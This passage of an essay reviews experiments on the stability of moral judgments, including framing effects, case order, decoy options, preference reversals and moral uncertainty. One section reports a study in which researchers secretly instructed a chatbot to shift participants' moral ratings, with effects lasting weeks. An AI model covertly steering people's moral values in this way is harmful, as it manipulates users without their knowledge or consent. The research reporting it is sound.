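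This test is somewhat circular, because the choices used to estimate the weights seem to have included answers to the repeated pairs. If Ruth split her answers evenly on a pair, that alone would push the estimated scores for those two patients closer together. Keswani and colleagues avoided the problem in their later study by estimating the weights only from pairs they did not repeat. They still found that people's answers were less stable on pairs with closer scores.

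The close-call explanation therefore has good support, but it is compatible both with errors in applying fixed values and with shifting priorities. Boerstler and colleagues raise a third possibility, that people are indifferent between patients they rate about equally and simply pick one. Their answers would then vary even though their way of deciding never changed.

Close calls are also hard to study. A researcher learns little about Ruth's weights from an easy pair, because she would give the same answer with many different weights. Hard pairs give the researcher much more information about where one consideration begins to outweigh another, but a single answer is least reliable on those pairs. Repeating the question improves reliability only slowly. If Ruth has a 55 percent chance of choosing A each time, a researcher who asks her nine times and takes the more frequent answer will still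 record a preference for B 38 percent of the time.

### Whether priorities shift between sessions

Repeated questions show whether a person's answers change. A researcher can also use the answers to the other questions to estimate the person's priorities separately for each session and then compare the estimates.

Boerstler and colleagues built a statistical model of each participant's choices in each session and used it to predict a choice for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for about 80 percent of pairs, somewhat more often than models of different people did. The researchers also built models in the same way from the choices of an artificial rule that never changes. These gave the same prediction for about 88 percent of pairs, because 60 choices are too few to recover even a perfectly consistent rule. The researchers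 took the gap between 80 and 88 percent as evidence that people change how they decide.

The comparison doesn't justify so strong a conclusion. The artificial rule always gives the same answer to the same case, but a person with fixed priorities can waver over close calls. Models trained on her choices would have noisier data and so disagree more often, even though her priorities hadn't changed. A fairer comparison would use simulated people who have fixed priorities but waver as often as the participants did.

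Keswani and colleagues ran a much larger version of the experiment, with eight features for each patient. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, they analyzed the 404 who had completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart on average. Participants again saw the same six pairs twice per session, so each person answered each pair six to ten times.

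Some pairs required more trade-offs between features than others. In the simplest pairs, one patient was ahead on seven features and the other on one, while in the most difficult, each was ahead on four. Average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 percent and was lower on the simplest pairs.

The paper's descriptions of two statistics do not match its formula and numbers. It describes response stability as the share of answers that deviate from a person's dominant answer, but its formula gives the share that match it. Only the formula fits the stated range of 0.5 to 1. The paper also describes a positive correlation between the time separating two sessions and the agreement between their models, but the correlation is −0.12, so agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew.

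This fall is some evidence of drift, because pure wavering would produce as much disagreement after two days as after a week. In three of four tests on the least stable participants, models trained on one session also made worse predictions the further ahead they had to predict. This too is some evidence of drift, because wavering alone should make a person equally hard to predict at any distance.

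### Four patterns of change

To look for different kinds of change, the researchers grouped participants by how steady their answers to the repeated pairs were and by how well the models from successive sessions agreed.

| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from successive sessions | People | How they used the features over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steadier | More similar | 147 | Began with few features and came to rely more on the most important one |
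| Steadier | Less similar | 49 | Began with more features, then also came to rely more on the most important one |
| Less steady | More similar | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change |
| Less steady | Less similar | 153 | Used many features throughout, and changed how much weight they gave each |

Entropy measures how many features a person used. It is 0 if a single feature decides everything and about 2.1 if all eight count equally. It fell over the sessions in the first two groups and stayed high in the other two.

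The groups are less distinct than the table makes them look. The researchers split participants at the median each time, so about half would count as less steady even if everyone were very steady. The evidence that the last group's priorities changed is also weaker than it first appears. For this group, Keswani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.74 between the session number and the total change in the importance of the features. But that total adds up the changes from every session so far, so it can never fall. It would rise even for someone whose priorities stayed fixed, because each session's estimates contain some error. The high total in this group is more informative, but it could also partly reflect noisy answers. People in this group also answered faster than those in the third group, which may mean they thought less about each pair.

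### Fatigue, learning and new values

Suppose Ruth begins by weighing all eight features and by the fifth session gives every kidney to whoever would gain the most years of life. She may be tired of the task and have fallen back on the easiest rule. She may have learned, after comparing 300 pairs, that she had cared most about years of life all along. Or she may have changed her mind and now believe that only medical benefit should count. In all three cases her entropy falls and her answers become steadier, so the cause can't be determined from either measure.

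Response times don't settle the question, since people speed up both when they stop trying and when they become practiced. The timing of the sessions might help a little. A session took about 22 minutes, and ordinary tiredness should wear off before the next one two days later. If Ruth used one feature at the end of each session but returned to all eight at the start of the next, fatigue would be the likely cause. But boredom with the whole study would not wear off between sessions, and we couldn't tell from the timing whether she had discovered an old value or adopted a new one.

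Keswani and colleagues also asked the people who finished all five sessions how they had decided. Participants in the two steadier groups tended to rate more features as important than their choices reflected. They may still have cared about those features but stopped making the effort to use them, which would favor fatigue as the explanation. Or they may have simplified their values and described themselves as they used to be. The difference in this mismatch between these groups and the others barely reached statistical significance, and it did not appear when participants ranked the features or described their strategy in writing.

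Asking people for their reasons as they go might reveal more, but it can change their answers. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes research by Ng, Luke and Gawronski in which thinking about reasons made people's judgments of dilemmas more sensitive to moral norms. The researchers did not control which reasons people thought about, so it is unclear what kind of reasoning caused the shift. If a study asked Ruth to justify every choice, her answers might therefore be more reflective than those she gave in the original experiment.

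### Legitimate and arbitrary changes

A change of answer is legitimate if the person makes it because of a morally relevant consideration, and arbitrary if it comes from something irrelevant, such as tiredness or the layout of the screen. Rehren gives two examples of good reasons to change a moral judgment: meeting a compelling counterargument, and noticing that the judgment conflicts with others one holds. Ruth might read an argument that counting dependents is unfair to people without families, or notice that she ignored dependents in every comparison except this one. In the second case, she would know that she has to change something, but not whether to revise this answer or all the others.

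Whether a change in moral judgment lasts is useful evidence of whether it was reasonable, but doesn't settle the question. A person could accept an argument one week, then hear a convincing reply the next and return to their first view. Both changes would be reasonable, but a researcher who had only the person's answers would think they were wavering.

A change can also last without being legitimate. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if a person had rated an act above the midpoint of the nine-point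 scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below.

Among the 47 people who returned about two weeks later, average ratings had fallen from 7.5 to 6.8 for acts the chatbot had urged them to judge leniently. For the 26 people it had urged to judge some acts more strictly, average ratings of those acts had risen from 3.2 to 4.7. Average ratings barely changed after the neutral conversations. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that participants had not noticed the attempt to persuade them.

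Part of these shifts could be due to chance. The chatbot always pushed toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle when people give them again, even without persuasion. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because the acts they covered had average initial ratings near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. If they are right, anyone who judged a change only by whether it lasted would mistake covert persuasion for a considered change of mind.

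The obvious remedy is to ask whether the person would still accept the change after learning its cause. She might well go back to her first rating if she learned that the chatbot would have argued the opposite had that rating been lower. But she might also decide that the chatbot had given her a good argument, whatever its instructions were. Knowing where the argument came from gives her a reason to examine it again, but she still has to judge whether it is sound.

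Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest an experiment in which researchers give people arguments against some of their judgments between sessions and see what changes. If people change their answers in response to an argument, the changes should be more common on the dilemmas the argument concerns than on the others. The changes should also carry over to new cases where the same argument applies, which a slip or a passing mood would not explain.

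A person's answer can change arbitrarily even if she considered it carefully both times. On Monday Ruth may choose A because A looks after a parent, and on Tuesday she may choose B because B would live ten years longer. Both reasons are relevant, but she has no reason for the switch, since she learned nothing in between that made caring for a parent matter less.

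## Judgments that depend on how the question is put

The evidence for irrationality is strongest when a person's answers depend on something nobody would defend as a reason, such as whether a question mentions the people who will live or the people who will die. Random errors can't explain this pattern, because they would be equally common under both wordings.

Procedure invariance is the requirement that equivalent ways of asking a question yield the same ranking. People can easily meet it if they answer from a ranking they already hold. They may not meet it if they form a preference while answering, because the question helps shape this constructed preference. The requirement applies only when the questions are equivalent. Participants in the war study protected civilians more when the soldiers had volunteered, but this doesn't violate procedure invariance, because the researchers had changed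 the facts of the case.

### Lives saved and lives lost

The classic example comes from a 1981 experiment by Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) describes in full. Participants read that a disease would kill 600 people unless the government acted. In one version, the first program would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72 percent favored the first program. In the other version, 400 people would die under the first program, and the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. The outcomes were identical, but only 22 percent of those who read this version favored the first program. If the two groups were otherwise alike,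 at least half the participants would have answered differently had they read the other version.

Few moral questions produce an effect as large as the original disease problem, where the difference was about 1.2 standard deviations. McDonald and colleagues combined 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, in which researchers described the same moral options in terms of good or bad outcomes. When different people read the two versions, their answers differed by an average of 0.50 standard deviations, which means a typical member of one group scored higher than about 69 percent of the other. Journals seem to have favored studies with large effects, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to 0.22, or about 59 percent.

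Wording can change many people's answers even when its average effect is small. An earlier review by Demaree-Cotton concluded from the differences between groups that wording leaves about 80 percent of moral intuitions unchanged. McDonald and colleagues reject this inference. If 50 people in 100 favor a program under one wording and 30 in 100 under the other, the wording might have changed 20 people's answers, or it might have moved 35 people one way and 15 the other. The difference between groups gives only the minimum number of people affected. A better count requires giving both versions to the same people, which only 19 of the 109 articles did.

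The wording of a question also affects experts' judgments. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave similar problems to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Among the philosophers, 79 percent chose the risky program when the question mentioned deaths and 32 percent when it mentioned people saved. In the other group, the figures were 83 and 43 percent. Half the participants were told to consider different ways of describing the case and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took much longer to answer, but the wording affected them no less. Philosophers who claimed expertise on framing effects did no better, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

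The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that these answers might be reasonable, because people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400." On that reading, the certain program does sound better in the first version than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts presumably knew the numbers were exact. They also point out that each participant answered two such problems with opposite wordings, and that the second answers were closer to an even split, although the words meant the same as before. Some participants may have noticed that they had just answered much the same question and tried not to contradict themselves. If so, they didn't regard the wording as a reason to answer differently.

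### The order of the cases

Each participant judged two versions of the trolley problem, Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a track where it will kill one person instead of five. In Push, someone shoves a hiker in front of the boxcar, and in Drop, someone opens a trapdoor under the victim. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

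| Case | Average rating when seen first | Average rating when seen second | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

On average, people rated diverting the boxcar as slightly good if they read about it first and slightly bad if they had just read about a more violent way of saving five people. The order affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. Among 99 professors who specialized in ethics, 26 percent gave both acts the same rating when the diversion came first, and 56 percent did when it came second.

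It is well established that the order in which moral dilemmas are presented affects judgments about particular cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size in philosophers and two comparison groups. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, repeated the test with 162 people. Participants rated Switch 0.60 standard deviations less acceptable when it came after Push, but order did not affect their ratings of Push. The evidence that order affects support for general principles is weaker. In the 2012 study, 62 percent of philosophers supported the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than doing so as a side effect, with one order and 46 percent with the other. In the later study, support was 59 percent when Switch came first and 62 percent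 when it came second, a difference that chance could easily produce.

One explanation is that the horror of pushing a man to his death affects the next judgment. Mihailov and colleagues tested this by replacing the victims with teacups. Participants decided whether someone should break one cup to save five, either by diverting a toy train or by throwing a cup at a toy truck. Order affected both judgments, by 0.45 and 0.27 standard deviations, although breaking a teacup is unlikely to horrify anyone. But when other participants judged only whether a household rule against breaking cups had been violated, order made no detectable difference. Perhaps order influences people only when they have some room for judgment.

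Another theory is that Push draws attention to the link between the agent's act and a death, and that people then notice the same link in Switch and judge it more harshly. This makes the effect look less foolish, because people who read Push first may be responding to something about Switch that they would otherwise have missed. The defense is less convincing for philosophers, because 77 percent of them said they already knew the trolley problem and the doctrine of double effect, and they shouldn't have needed a reminder that the person on the side track dies.

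### A shortcut in health-care choices

In *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, Voorhoeve, Stefansson and Wallace (2018) designed an experiment in which a shortcut would lead people to choices that no standard theory of justice supports. They asked 82 people in London, mostly students, which of two groups of patients the National Health Service should treat. Everyone faced the same 16 choices three times, in random order. The patients were in their mid-thirties and would live a normal lifespan with or without treatment, but treatment would restore them to perfect health. A scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health) showed how well off they would be without treatment.

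Five of the options formed a series.

| Option | Well-being without treatment | Gain for each patient | Patients | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | 12 | 2.64 |

The patients in B are worse off than those in A, so a theory that gives priority to the worst off favors B. Treating them also produces more total well-being, so utilitarianism favors B too. Theories that give some weight to each concern must also favor B. Yet 58 percent of participants chose A at least two times out of three.

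The shortcut is the similarity heuristic that Voorhoeve and Binmore used to explain cycles in judgments about small differences in pain. People using it first look for an option that is better in every respect. Neither option is, because A helps more patients but B helps each patient more. They then look for a respect in which the options are similar. Gains of 0.05 and 0.09 look similar, but 48 and 27 patients don't, so they choose A because it helps more patients.

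People need another criterion when options seem similar in both respects or different in both, and in these cases most favored the worse off. As the gap in well-being grew, the share who preferred A fell from 42 percent against C to 32 percent against D and 23 percent against E. This pattern would be hard to explain if people simply alternated between helping more patients and helping worse-off ones, since they would then choose A over E as often as A over B.

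The heuristic should therefore produce cycles in which someone prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A. The researchers counted an answer as a person's preference if that person gave it at least twice. They excluded three participants who failed a simple attention test. Of the other 79 participants, 59 percent had no cycles, 35 percent had cycles that the heuristic could explain and 5 percent had cycles that it couldn't.

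How often random errors produce each kind of cycle depends on the person's ranking, so Voorhoeve and colleagues are not quite right to argue that they would produce both kinds equally often. Someone who always favors the larger group needs only one error to produce a cycle of the predicted kind, while someone who always favors the worse off needs two. But "save the greater number" best described only 13 percent of participants, too few to account for the 35 percent with predicted cycles. The similarity heuristic best described 42 percent, and it matched 78.5 percent of their choices. Participants' explanations also support the heuristic. One wrote that A helped 21 more people and that the severity of the problem differed by only 0.04.

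Another choice is evidence against the idea that people were trying to maximize total well-being and got the multiplication wrong. Participants could give 50 fairly healthy people a gain of 0.20 each or give 10 people near death a gain of 0.95 each. The totals, 10 and 9.5, are easy to work out, but 86 percent chose the smaller group and the smaller total. About half of all participants favored the better off in the choice between A and B and the worse off in this one, while only 5 percent did the reverse.

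The display may have strengthened the effect, because it showed the number of patients in much larger type than the levels of well-being and never stated the size of each gain, so participants had to subtract or judge by eye. The figure of two-fifths therefore applies to this presentation and these mostly student participants. The heuristic is also flexible enough to fit some findings too easily. In a 1997 survey by Choudhry and colleagues, most senior Canadian health professionals preferred giving 500 cancer patients twenty more years of life to giving 10,000 patients one more year, though the total is the same. Voorhoeve and colleagues suspect that people used the heuristic here too, because a gain of one year leaves each of the 10,000 in a similar position. They admit that people who compared the size of the gain with the number of patients would find the options different in both respects,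 and the heuristic would then not favor either option.

### Ratings, choices and missing numbers

Researchers can also keep the options and wording the same and change the task. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies in which 719 participants judged pairs of acts that each kill one person. In each pair, one act killed directly and brutally but saved many people, while the other killed indirectly and saved a few. An earlier conference version, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, gives the averages for five studies, most of which compared saving 100 people with saving five.

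In the first study, some participants rated only one kind of act and others rated both side by side. Higher ratings meant the act was more right. Among participants who rated only one kind, the brutal act averaged 0.13 and the indirect act 1.32. Among those who rated both, the averages were 0.59 and 0.50. The order reversed, but the difference between the side-by-side ratings is so small that it is more cautious to say the gap disappeared.

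The two situations may not be fully equivalent, either. Someone who sees only one act has nothing to compare it with and may not know whether 100 lives is a lot for such a question. Ratings can also depend on an unspoken standard, so a person can call a mouse large and an elephant small without thinking the mouse is bigger. This defense applies less easily when people compare both acts directly but report the result in different ways.

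The other studies used three ways of reporting a preference. In choice, Ruth says which act is more right. In rating, she scores each act. In matching, she fills in a missing number so that the two acts are equally right. Suppose the question is how many people a brutal killing would have to save to be as right as an indirect killing that saves five. If Ruth answers 20, she implies that brutally killing one person to save 100 is more right than the indirect killing. But if she has to choose between those two acts, she may pick the indirect killing.

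| Participants | Share of pairs favoring the brutal act in choice or rating | Share favoring it in matching |
|---|---|---|
| 97 people (choice or matching) | 60% | 92% |
| 93 people (rating or matching) | 53% | 93% |
| 134 students who did both, about two weeks apart | 53% | 86% |

Matching requires people to compare quantities, so the number of lives counts for more. When people choose or rate, the violence of the act stands out. The difference is large, but matching may exaggerate how much people care about numbers. Someone who thinks no number of lives could justify the brutal act cannot answer a matching question honestly. If she writes any number below 100 just to complete the task, the researchers count her as favoring the act.

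*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (Lemli and Landy, 2025) applied the same method to a less extreme problem. Participants compared two programs for patients with an invented cancer. One saved more patients but left the survivors with a symptom during treatment, such as chest pain, and the other saved fewer but removed the symptom. In one study, 138 students completed a matching task and either a choice or a rating task, at least 13 days apart. They favored saving more patients in 59 percent of pairs in the matching task and 44 percent in the choice or rating task.

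This study helps separate the effect of the method from ordinary inconsistency because the same students used both methods. Averaged over the nine pairs of programs, 29 percent of answers reversed in the predicted direction and 17 percent in the opposite direction. If the method made no difference, the two figures should be about equal. The 12-percentage-point difference is therefore evidence of a systematic effect, but most of the remaining reversals could have happened if the students had done the same task twice.

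A person's judgments can be transitive within each method of questioning and still contradict each other across methods. Suppose Ruth judges three acts that each kill one person.

| Act | People saved | Ruth's ranking when choosing | Ruth's ranking when matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stabbing the victim | 100 | Third | First |
| Dropping the victim through a trapdoor | 20 | Second | Second |
| Diverting a train toward the victim | 5 | First | Third |

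She ranks the acts by how violent they are when she chooses, and by how many people they save when she matches. Neither ranking contains a cycle, and she could repeat each one without error. A researcher who used only choices and one who used only matching would both find her entirely consistent, but they would report opposite moral preferences. A test of transitivity or GARP can't detect this if all its questions are put in the same way.

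Lemli and Landy call such reversals a clear departure from rationality, because one option can't be both better and worse than another by the same standard. A shopper might say that a watch is worth more than a coat and still prefer to own the coat, since value and desire are different. Lemli and Landy argue that this excuse doesn't apply when every version of the question asks which option is more ethical.

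### A third option that nobody should pick

A choice between two options can also depend on a third that is plainly worse than one of them. In *Ethical choice reversals* (2024), Hao and Lewis asked 51 students to choose among rescue plans after a hurricane. Plan A had a 40 percent chance of saving 25 people and plan B a 30 percent chance of saving 33, so the expected number of lives saved was almost the same. Some earlier experiments compared choices from two options with choices from three, but Hao and Lewis always offered three and changed only the third. It had either a 40 percent chance of saving 22 people, which is clearly worse than A, or a 25 percent chance of saving 33, which is clearly worse than B.

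The inferior plan, or decoy, tends to attract people to whichever plan beats it. Most participants gave the same answer in both versions. When someone switched between A and B, the switch was toward the plan that beat the decoy 84 percent of the time if the decoy was worse than that plan in one respect, and 76 percent if it was worse in both. With a control decoy that was worse than both A and B, switches did not clearly follow the decoy's position.

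Hao and Lewis then tried other moral problems, including which prisoner to release from an overcrowded jail and whether to buy cheaper boots from a company that treats its workers badly. The results were less regular, and among 475 people who answered the two versions a day apart, the decoy had a clear effect in only some scenarios. In the boots scenario, only about a quarter of the changed answers moved toward the option the decoy was meant to favor. After the researchers increased the price differences, more than four-fifths did. In that last experiment, 456 people answered both versions in a single session and gave the same answer about 80 percent of the time, perhaps because they remembered it.

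Differences in people's values explain part of this irregularity. Suppose one prisoner robbed a child to buy medicine for his own sick child, and another robbed a child to buy medicine for his sick parent. The researchers treated the second as the decoy because most of the 57 students in a preliminary survey found the first motive more forgivable. For someone who thinks the opposite, the intended decoy is the better option. Hao and Lewis simulated 500 people with rankings drawn from the survey, and the simulation reproduced much of the variation between scenarios. Individual rankings can therefore explain why a decoy works in one scenario and fails in another, but not why decoys influence choices at all.

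Hao and Lewis don't regard the effect as proof of irrationality. If people can estimate the value of each plan only roughly, seeing that A certainly beats something is a small piece of evidence in A's favor. In their experiment with money gambles, participants who followed the decoy more often chose gambles with higher expected winnings. They found no such link for the rescue plans, where nearly everyone did about as well as possible. The explanation also fits questions of estimation, such as how many lives a plan will probably save, better than questions of value. For example, considering a third prisoner doesn't help Ruth decide how much weight a robber's motive should have relative to his victim's age.

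### Real distinctions behind apparent biases

A different reply is that some supposed biases are correct responses to moral differences. Many people believe that harming someone is worse than failing to benefit them. Kahneman and others have tried to explain this belief as a form of loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. On this view the belief deserves little trust, because suggesting a different starting point can make the same outcome look like a loss or a missed gain. Voorhoeve and colleagues report that Kamm, Nebel, and Dreisbach and Guevara have offered competing explanations, on which people who make such judgments are responding to something morally significant.

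Sometimes the starting point is clearly more than a matter of wording. If surgeons have already transplanted a kidney into patient A, giving it to B means cutting it out of A's body. Ruth can reasonably object to that even if she would have given the kidney to B in the first place. But this defense doesn't work for the disease problem, because "200 will be saved" and "400 will die" describe the same program, with the same starting point and the same people harmed.

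Whether people distinguish between doing and allowing harm can depend on whether they judge the options separately or together. Bartels (2008), in *Principled Moral Sentiment and the Flexibility of Moral Judgment and Decision Making*, asked people about policies that damage a resource to prevent greater damage to it. When people judged such a policy alone, their approval depended partly on whether they accepted moral rules against doing harm. When they judged it beside a policy of letting the greater damage happen, only the total harm affected their approval. Comparing the policies may have helped them see that the distinction didn't matter, or the totals may have distracted them from a distinction that did. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and we can never tell from a reversal alone which of the two answers to distrust.

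The health-care experiment is harder to defend in this way, because its designers chose options on which the standard theories agree. A defender could still propose a less standard theory, on which the number of patients decides when the difference in severity is small. But that theory would lead from A to B to C and back to A, so the defender would have to give up transitivity, which Temkin thinks might be possible. Muñoz's suggestion of asking people whether they want to change an answer once they see the cycle applies here too. Without that, the choices are strong evidence that the usual theories of justice don't describe how people judge, and somewhat weaker evidence that the people were mistaken.

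### Whether unsettled values excuse the pattern

The remaining reply is that the features are irrelevant, but people don't go against their values by responding to them. If Ruth has never decided how many lives would outweigh a brutal killing, she has no earlier ranking that her answers could misreport. Several answers are open to her, and the way the question is asked influences which one she gives. *Moral preference reversals* draws a similar conclusion about the mechanism, that people construct at least some moral judgments in the moment.

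If this reply is right, irrelevant features should matter most where people are least decided, and some of the evidence fits. The order of the cases affected judgments of Switch much more than judgments of Push, which most people firmly condemn. Lemli and Landy note that well-rehearsed preferences are more stable than new ones, and limit their conclusions mainly to unfamiliar treatments. But philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less affected by order than other philosophers. Either their views were less settled than they thought, or settled views protect less against order effects than the reply implies.

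Unsettled values also explain only why an irrelevant feature can influence someone, not why it should. Suppose Ruth has no idea how tall a tower is and guesses higher after hearing a large, random number. Her ignorance makes the influence possible, but the number is not evidence of the tower's height. Someone who is uncertain how much risk is acceptable when lives are at stake likewise learns nothing relevant from a question that uses "die" instead of "saved," so the wording gives her no reason to become more confident that the risky program is right.

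If neither option is worse and Ruth treats her answer as a mere pick, letting the wording decide is no more foolish than tossing a coin. But participants in these experiments often said that one act was more right than another, and said or implied the opposite when asked by a different method. The two judgments can't both be true, even if the person who made them had no view of the matter an hour earlier.

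Choices that depend on how a question is put can also harm the chooser when someone else controls the question. An administrator who knows how decoys work could show Ruth a decoy that favors plan B, charge her a small fee to switch from plan A, then use another decoy to get her to pay to switch back. She would end up with the plan she started with, minus the fees. She can protect herself by sticking to her first choice unless she finds a reason to change it, but only if she realizes that the two plans are close for her.

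On this reply, Ruth does not have fixed values that she fails to follow, but her judgments still respond to things she would not accept as reasons. This fault is more serious the more firmly she holds her answers. If on Monday she says that the brutal act is definitely better, and two weeks later that it is definitely worse, unsettled values are no excuse, because she has presented them as settled. If she says both times that she is unsure and only leaning one way, she has described her state of mind accurately, and the researcher would be wrong to record the lean as a preference.

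## Moral uncertainty, indecision and incomparable options

If Ruth says she is 60 percent sure that patient A should get the kidney, she is describing moral uncertainty. Philosophers usually treat this as a matter of degree, so a person can believe a moral claim with any confidence from 0 to 100 percent. This confidence is separate from how much is at stake. Nissan-Rozen (2017), in *Reasoning with comparative moral judgements*, points out that someone can be equally certain that lying is wrong and that murder is wrong, and still think murder much worse.

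Moral uncertainty also differs from uncertainty about facts. Theisen (2024), in *On the Compatibility of Philosophical and Lay Concepts of Moral Uncertainty*, gives two examples. A truck driver who doesn't know whether anyone is standing in front of the truck is uncertain about a fact. A restaurant customer who knows how a cow lived and died, but isn't sure whether animals have a moral status that makes eating them wrong, is uncertain about a value. Ruth would be uncertain about a fact if she wondered whether someone else could look after A's parent. If she knew the answer and still hesitated, she would be uncertain how much that care counts against ten years of life.

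### Whether moral judgments can be more or less certain

Philosophers called non-cognitivists deny that moral judgments are beliefs. On their view, someone who calls an act wrong expresses something more like a desire that people not do it. In 2002, Michael Smith challenged them to explain moral uncertainty. Cohen, Nissan-Rozen and Maril explain the challenge in *Empirical Evidence for Moral Bayesianism*. A moral judgment has a degree of certitude (how sure the person is) and a degree of importance (how right or wrong the person thinks the act is). If the judgment is a belief, certitude is the person's confidence in it, and importance is part of what she believes. If it is a desire, its strength could correspond to importance, but non-cognitivists then need something else to correspond to certitude.

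The philosopher Nicholas Makins replies that moral uncertainty is ambivalence, so Ruth is unsure to the extent that her wish to help A conflicts with her wish to help B. Eriksson and Francén Olinder suggest instead that certitude is confidence in an ordinary descriptive claim. Ruth might firmly favor helping the needier patient but be unsure which one that is.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a measurable difference between beliefs and desires. If a host will serve either coffee or tea, a guest's confidence that it will be coffee and her confidence that it will be tea should add up to 100 percent, but she may want each very much. The researchers asked 355 people about beliefs, desires or moral dilemmas, with two possible answers to each question. Each person rated only one of the two answers, such as how appropriate it would be for their country to admit refugees or how appropriate it would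 be to send them back. The sum of the two answers' average ratings differed from 100 by 7.0 points for beliefs, 10.8 for moral judgments and 16.6 for desires. Moral judgments differed significantly from desires but not from beliefs.

This is some evidence that moral confidence behaves like belief. But a direct test of whether moral judgments matched beliefs was inconclusive. When people are asked how "appropriate" an act is, they may also report how right they think it is, not how sure they are. The totals combine ratings from different people, so they don't show that any one person's confidence adds up.

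Theisen asked people what they took moral uncertainty to be. In one study, most participants interpreted it as ambivalence. In a second study, which distinguished the alternatives more clearly, people interpreted it as uncertainty about their own or their culture's values in more than two thirds of cases. Their most common aim in resolving it was to learn about themselves. Goodwin and Darley found that people regard moral claims as more objective than tastes, but people may still not think of their own moral doubts as doubts about an objective fact.

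Smith also named a third degree, robustness, which is how stable a judgment is over time. Response stability measures something close to robustness rather than certitude, so Ruth's ten answers alone can't show how sure she was each time.

### Uncertain facts and uncertain values

Theisen and Markus Germar tested whether people distinguish uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values. They asked 265 people to describe an act they found hard to judge and then to rate statements about their doubts. The ratings fell into three clusters: missing information, unclear consequences and uncertain values. One statement in the third cluster was "Conflicting arguments come to my mind when judging this action." People with higher scores for uncertain values were less sure of their overall judgment, with a correlation of −0.56. The correlations for the two factual clusters were weaker, at about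 −0.3.

In a second study, 402 people judged eight scenarios about a ship in distress or a company facing public criticism. In the simplest company scenario, the company could choose a climate policy known to be 45 percent effective or one known to be 15 percent effective. Theisen and Germar created uncertainty about facts by making the effectiveness of one policy questionable. They created uncertainty about values by replacing one climate policy with a workplace safety policy, so that the company had to choose between two good aims.

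Each change mainly raised the score it was meant to raise, but also raised the other somewhat. The two kinds of uncertainty were strongly correlated (0.78). Much of the overlap came from how unsure people felt in general. After Theisen and Germar controlled for this, the conflict between aims had almost no effect on uncertainty about facts.

People can therefore tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart, at least roughly. But someone could report conflicting arguments because she doesn't know which option is better, because she feels torn, or because she is sure that neither is better. Participants also judged each scenario only once, so the study can't show whether the more uncertain participants would have changed their answers if asked again.

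### Why uncertainty alone does not make answers vary

Suppose exactly one of the two patients should get the kidney, and Ruth is 60 percent confident that it is A. If she wants to act rightly, she should pick A every time, which gives her a 0.60 chance of being right. If she picks A only 60 percent of the time, her chance of being right is

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Matching her choices to her confidence therefore lowers her chance of being right by eight percentage points. The loss is greatest at 75 percent confidence, where her chance falls from 0.75 to 0.625. It disappears only when she is certain or evenly divided.

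She might have a reason to mix her answers if she had to allocate ten real kidneys between ten identical pairs of patients. Always choosing A would leave a 40 percent chance of being wrong all ten times. Choosing A six times and B four times would guarantee at least four right choices but lower the expected number from 6 to 5.2. Someone who dreads being wrong every time might accept that. This reason is weak in a survey, where her answers don't affect any patients.

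Moral uncertainty alone therefore predicts that Ruth will give the same answer all ten times. If her answers vary, something else must vary, such as which considerations come to mind. Suppose that on seven days out of ten she thinks first of A's parent and is 75 percent confident in A. On the other three she thinks first of B's extra years and is 25 percent confident in A. Her average confidence in A is 60 percent, but she picks A 70 percent of the time. Her probability of choosing A depends on how often her confidence in A exceeds one half, not on how far above or below one half it is.

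A person's confidence in her answers can be very different from their stability. Someone who is always 51 percent confident in A has a response stability of 100 percent. Someone who is 99 percent confident in A one day and 99 percent confident in B the next never feels unsure, but her response stability is 50 percent.

In the study of 28 people whose choices fit the random utility model, the researchers concluded that moral preferences are uncertain. But the model describes only rankings that vary between occasions and doesn't include degrees of belief. To learn whether the participants were uncertain, researchers would have to ask them how confident they were in each answer. If uncertainty contributes to the variation, people should most often change the answers they are least confident in. Theisen and Germar cite research by Vega and colleagues in which people were more likely to revise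 moral judgments they were less certain of. This supports a link between uncertainty and variation, but doesn't show how much of the variation uncertainty explains.

### Stable answers that contradict each other

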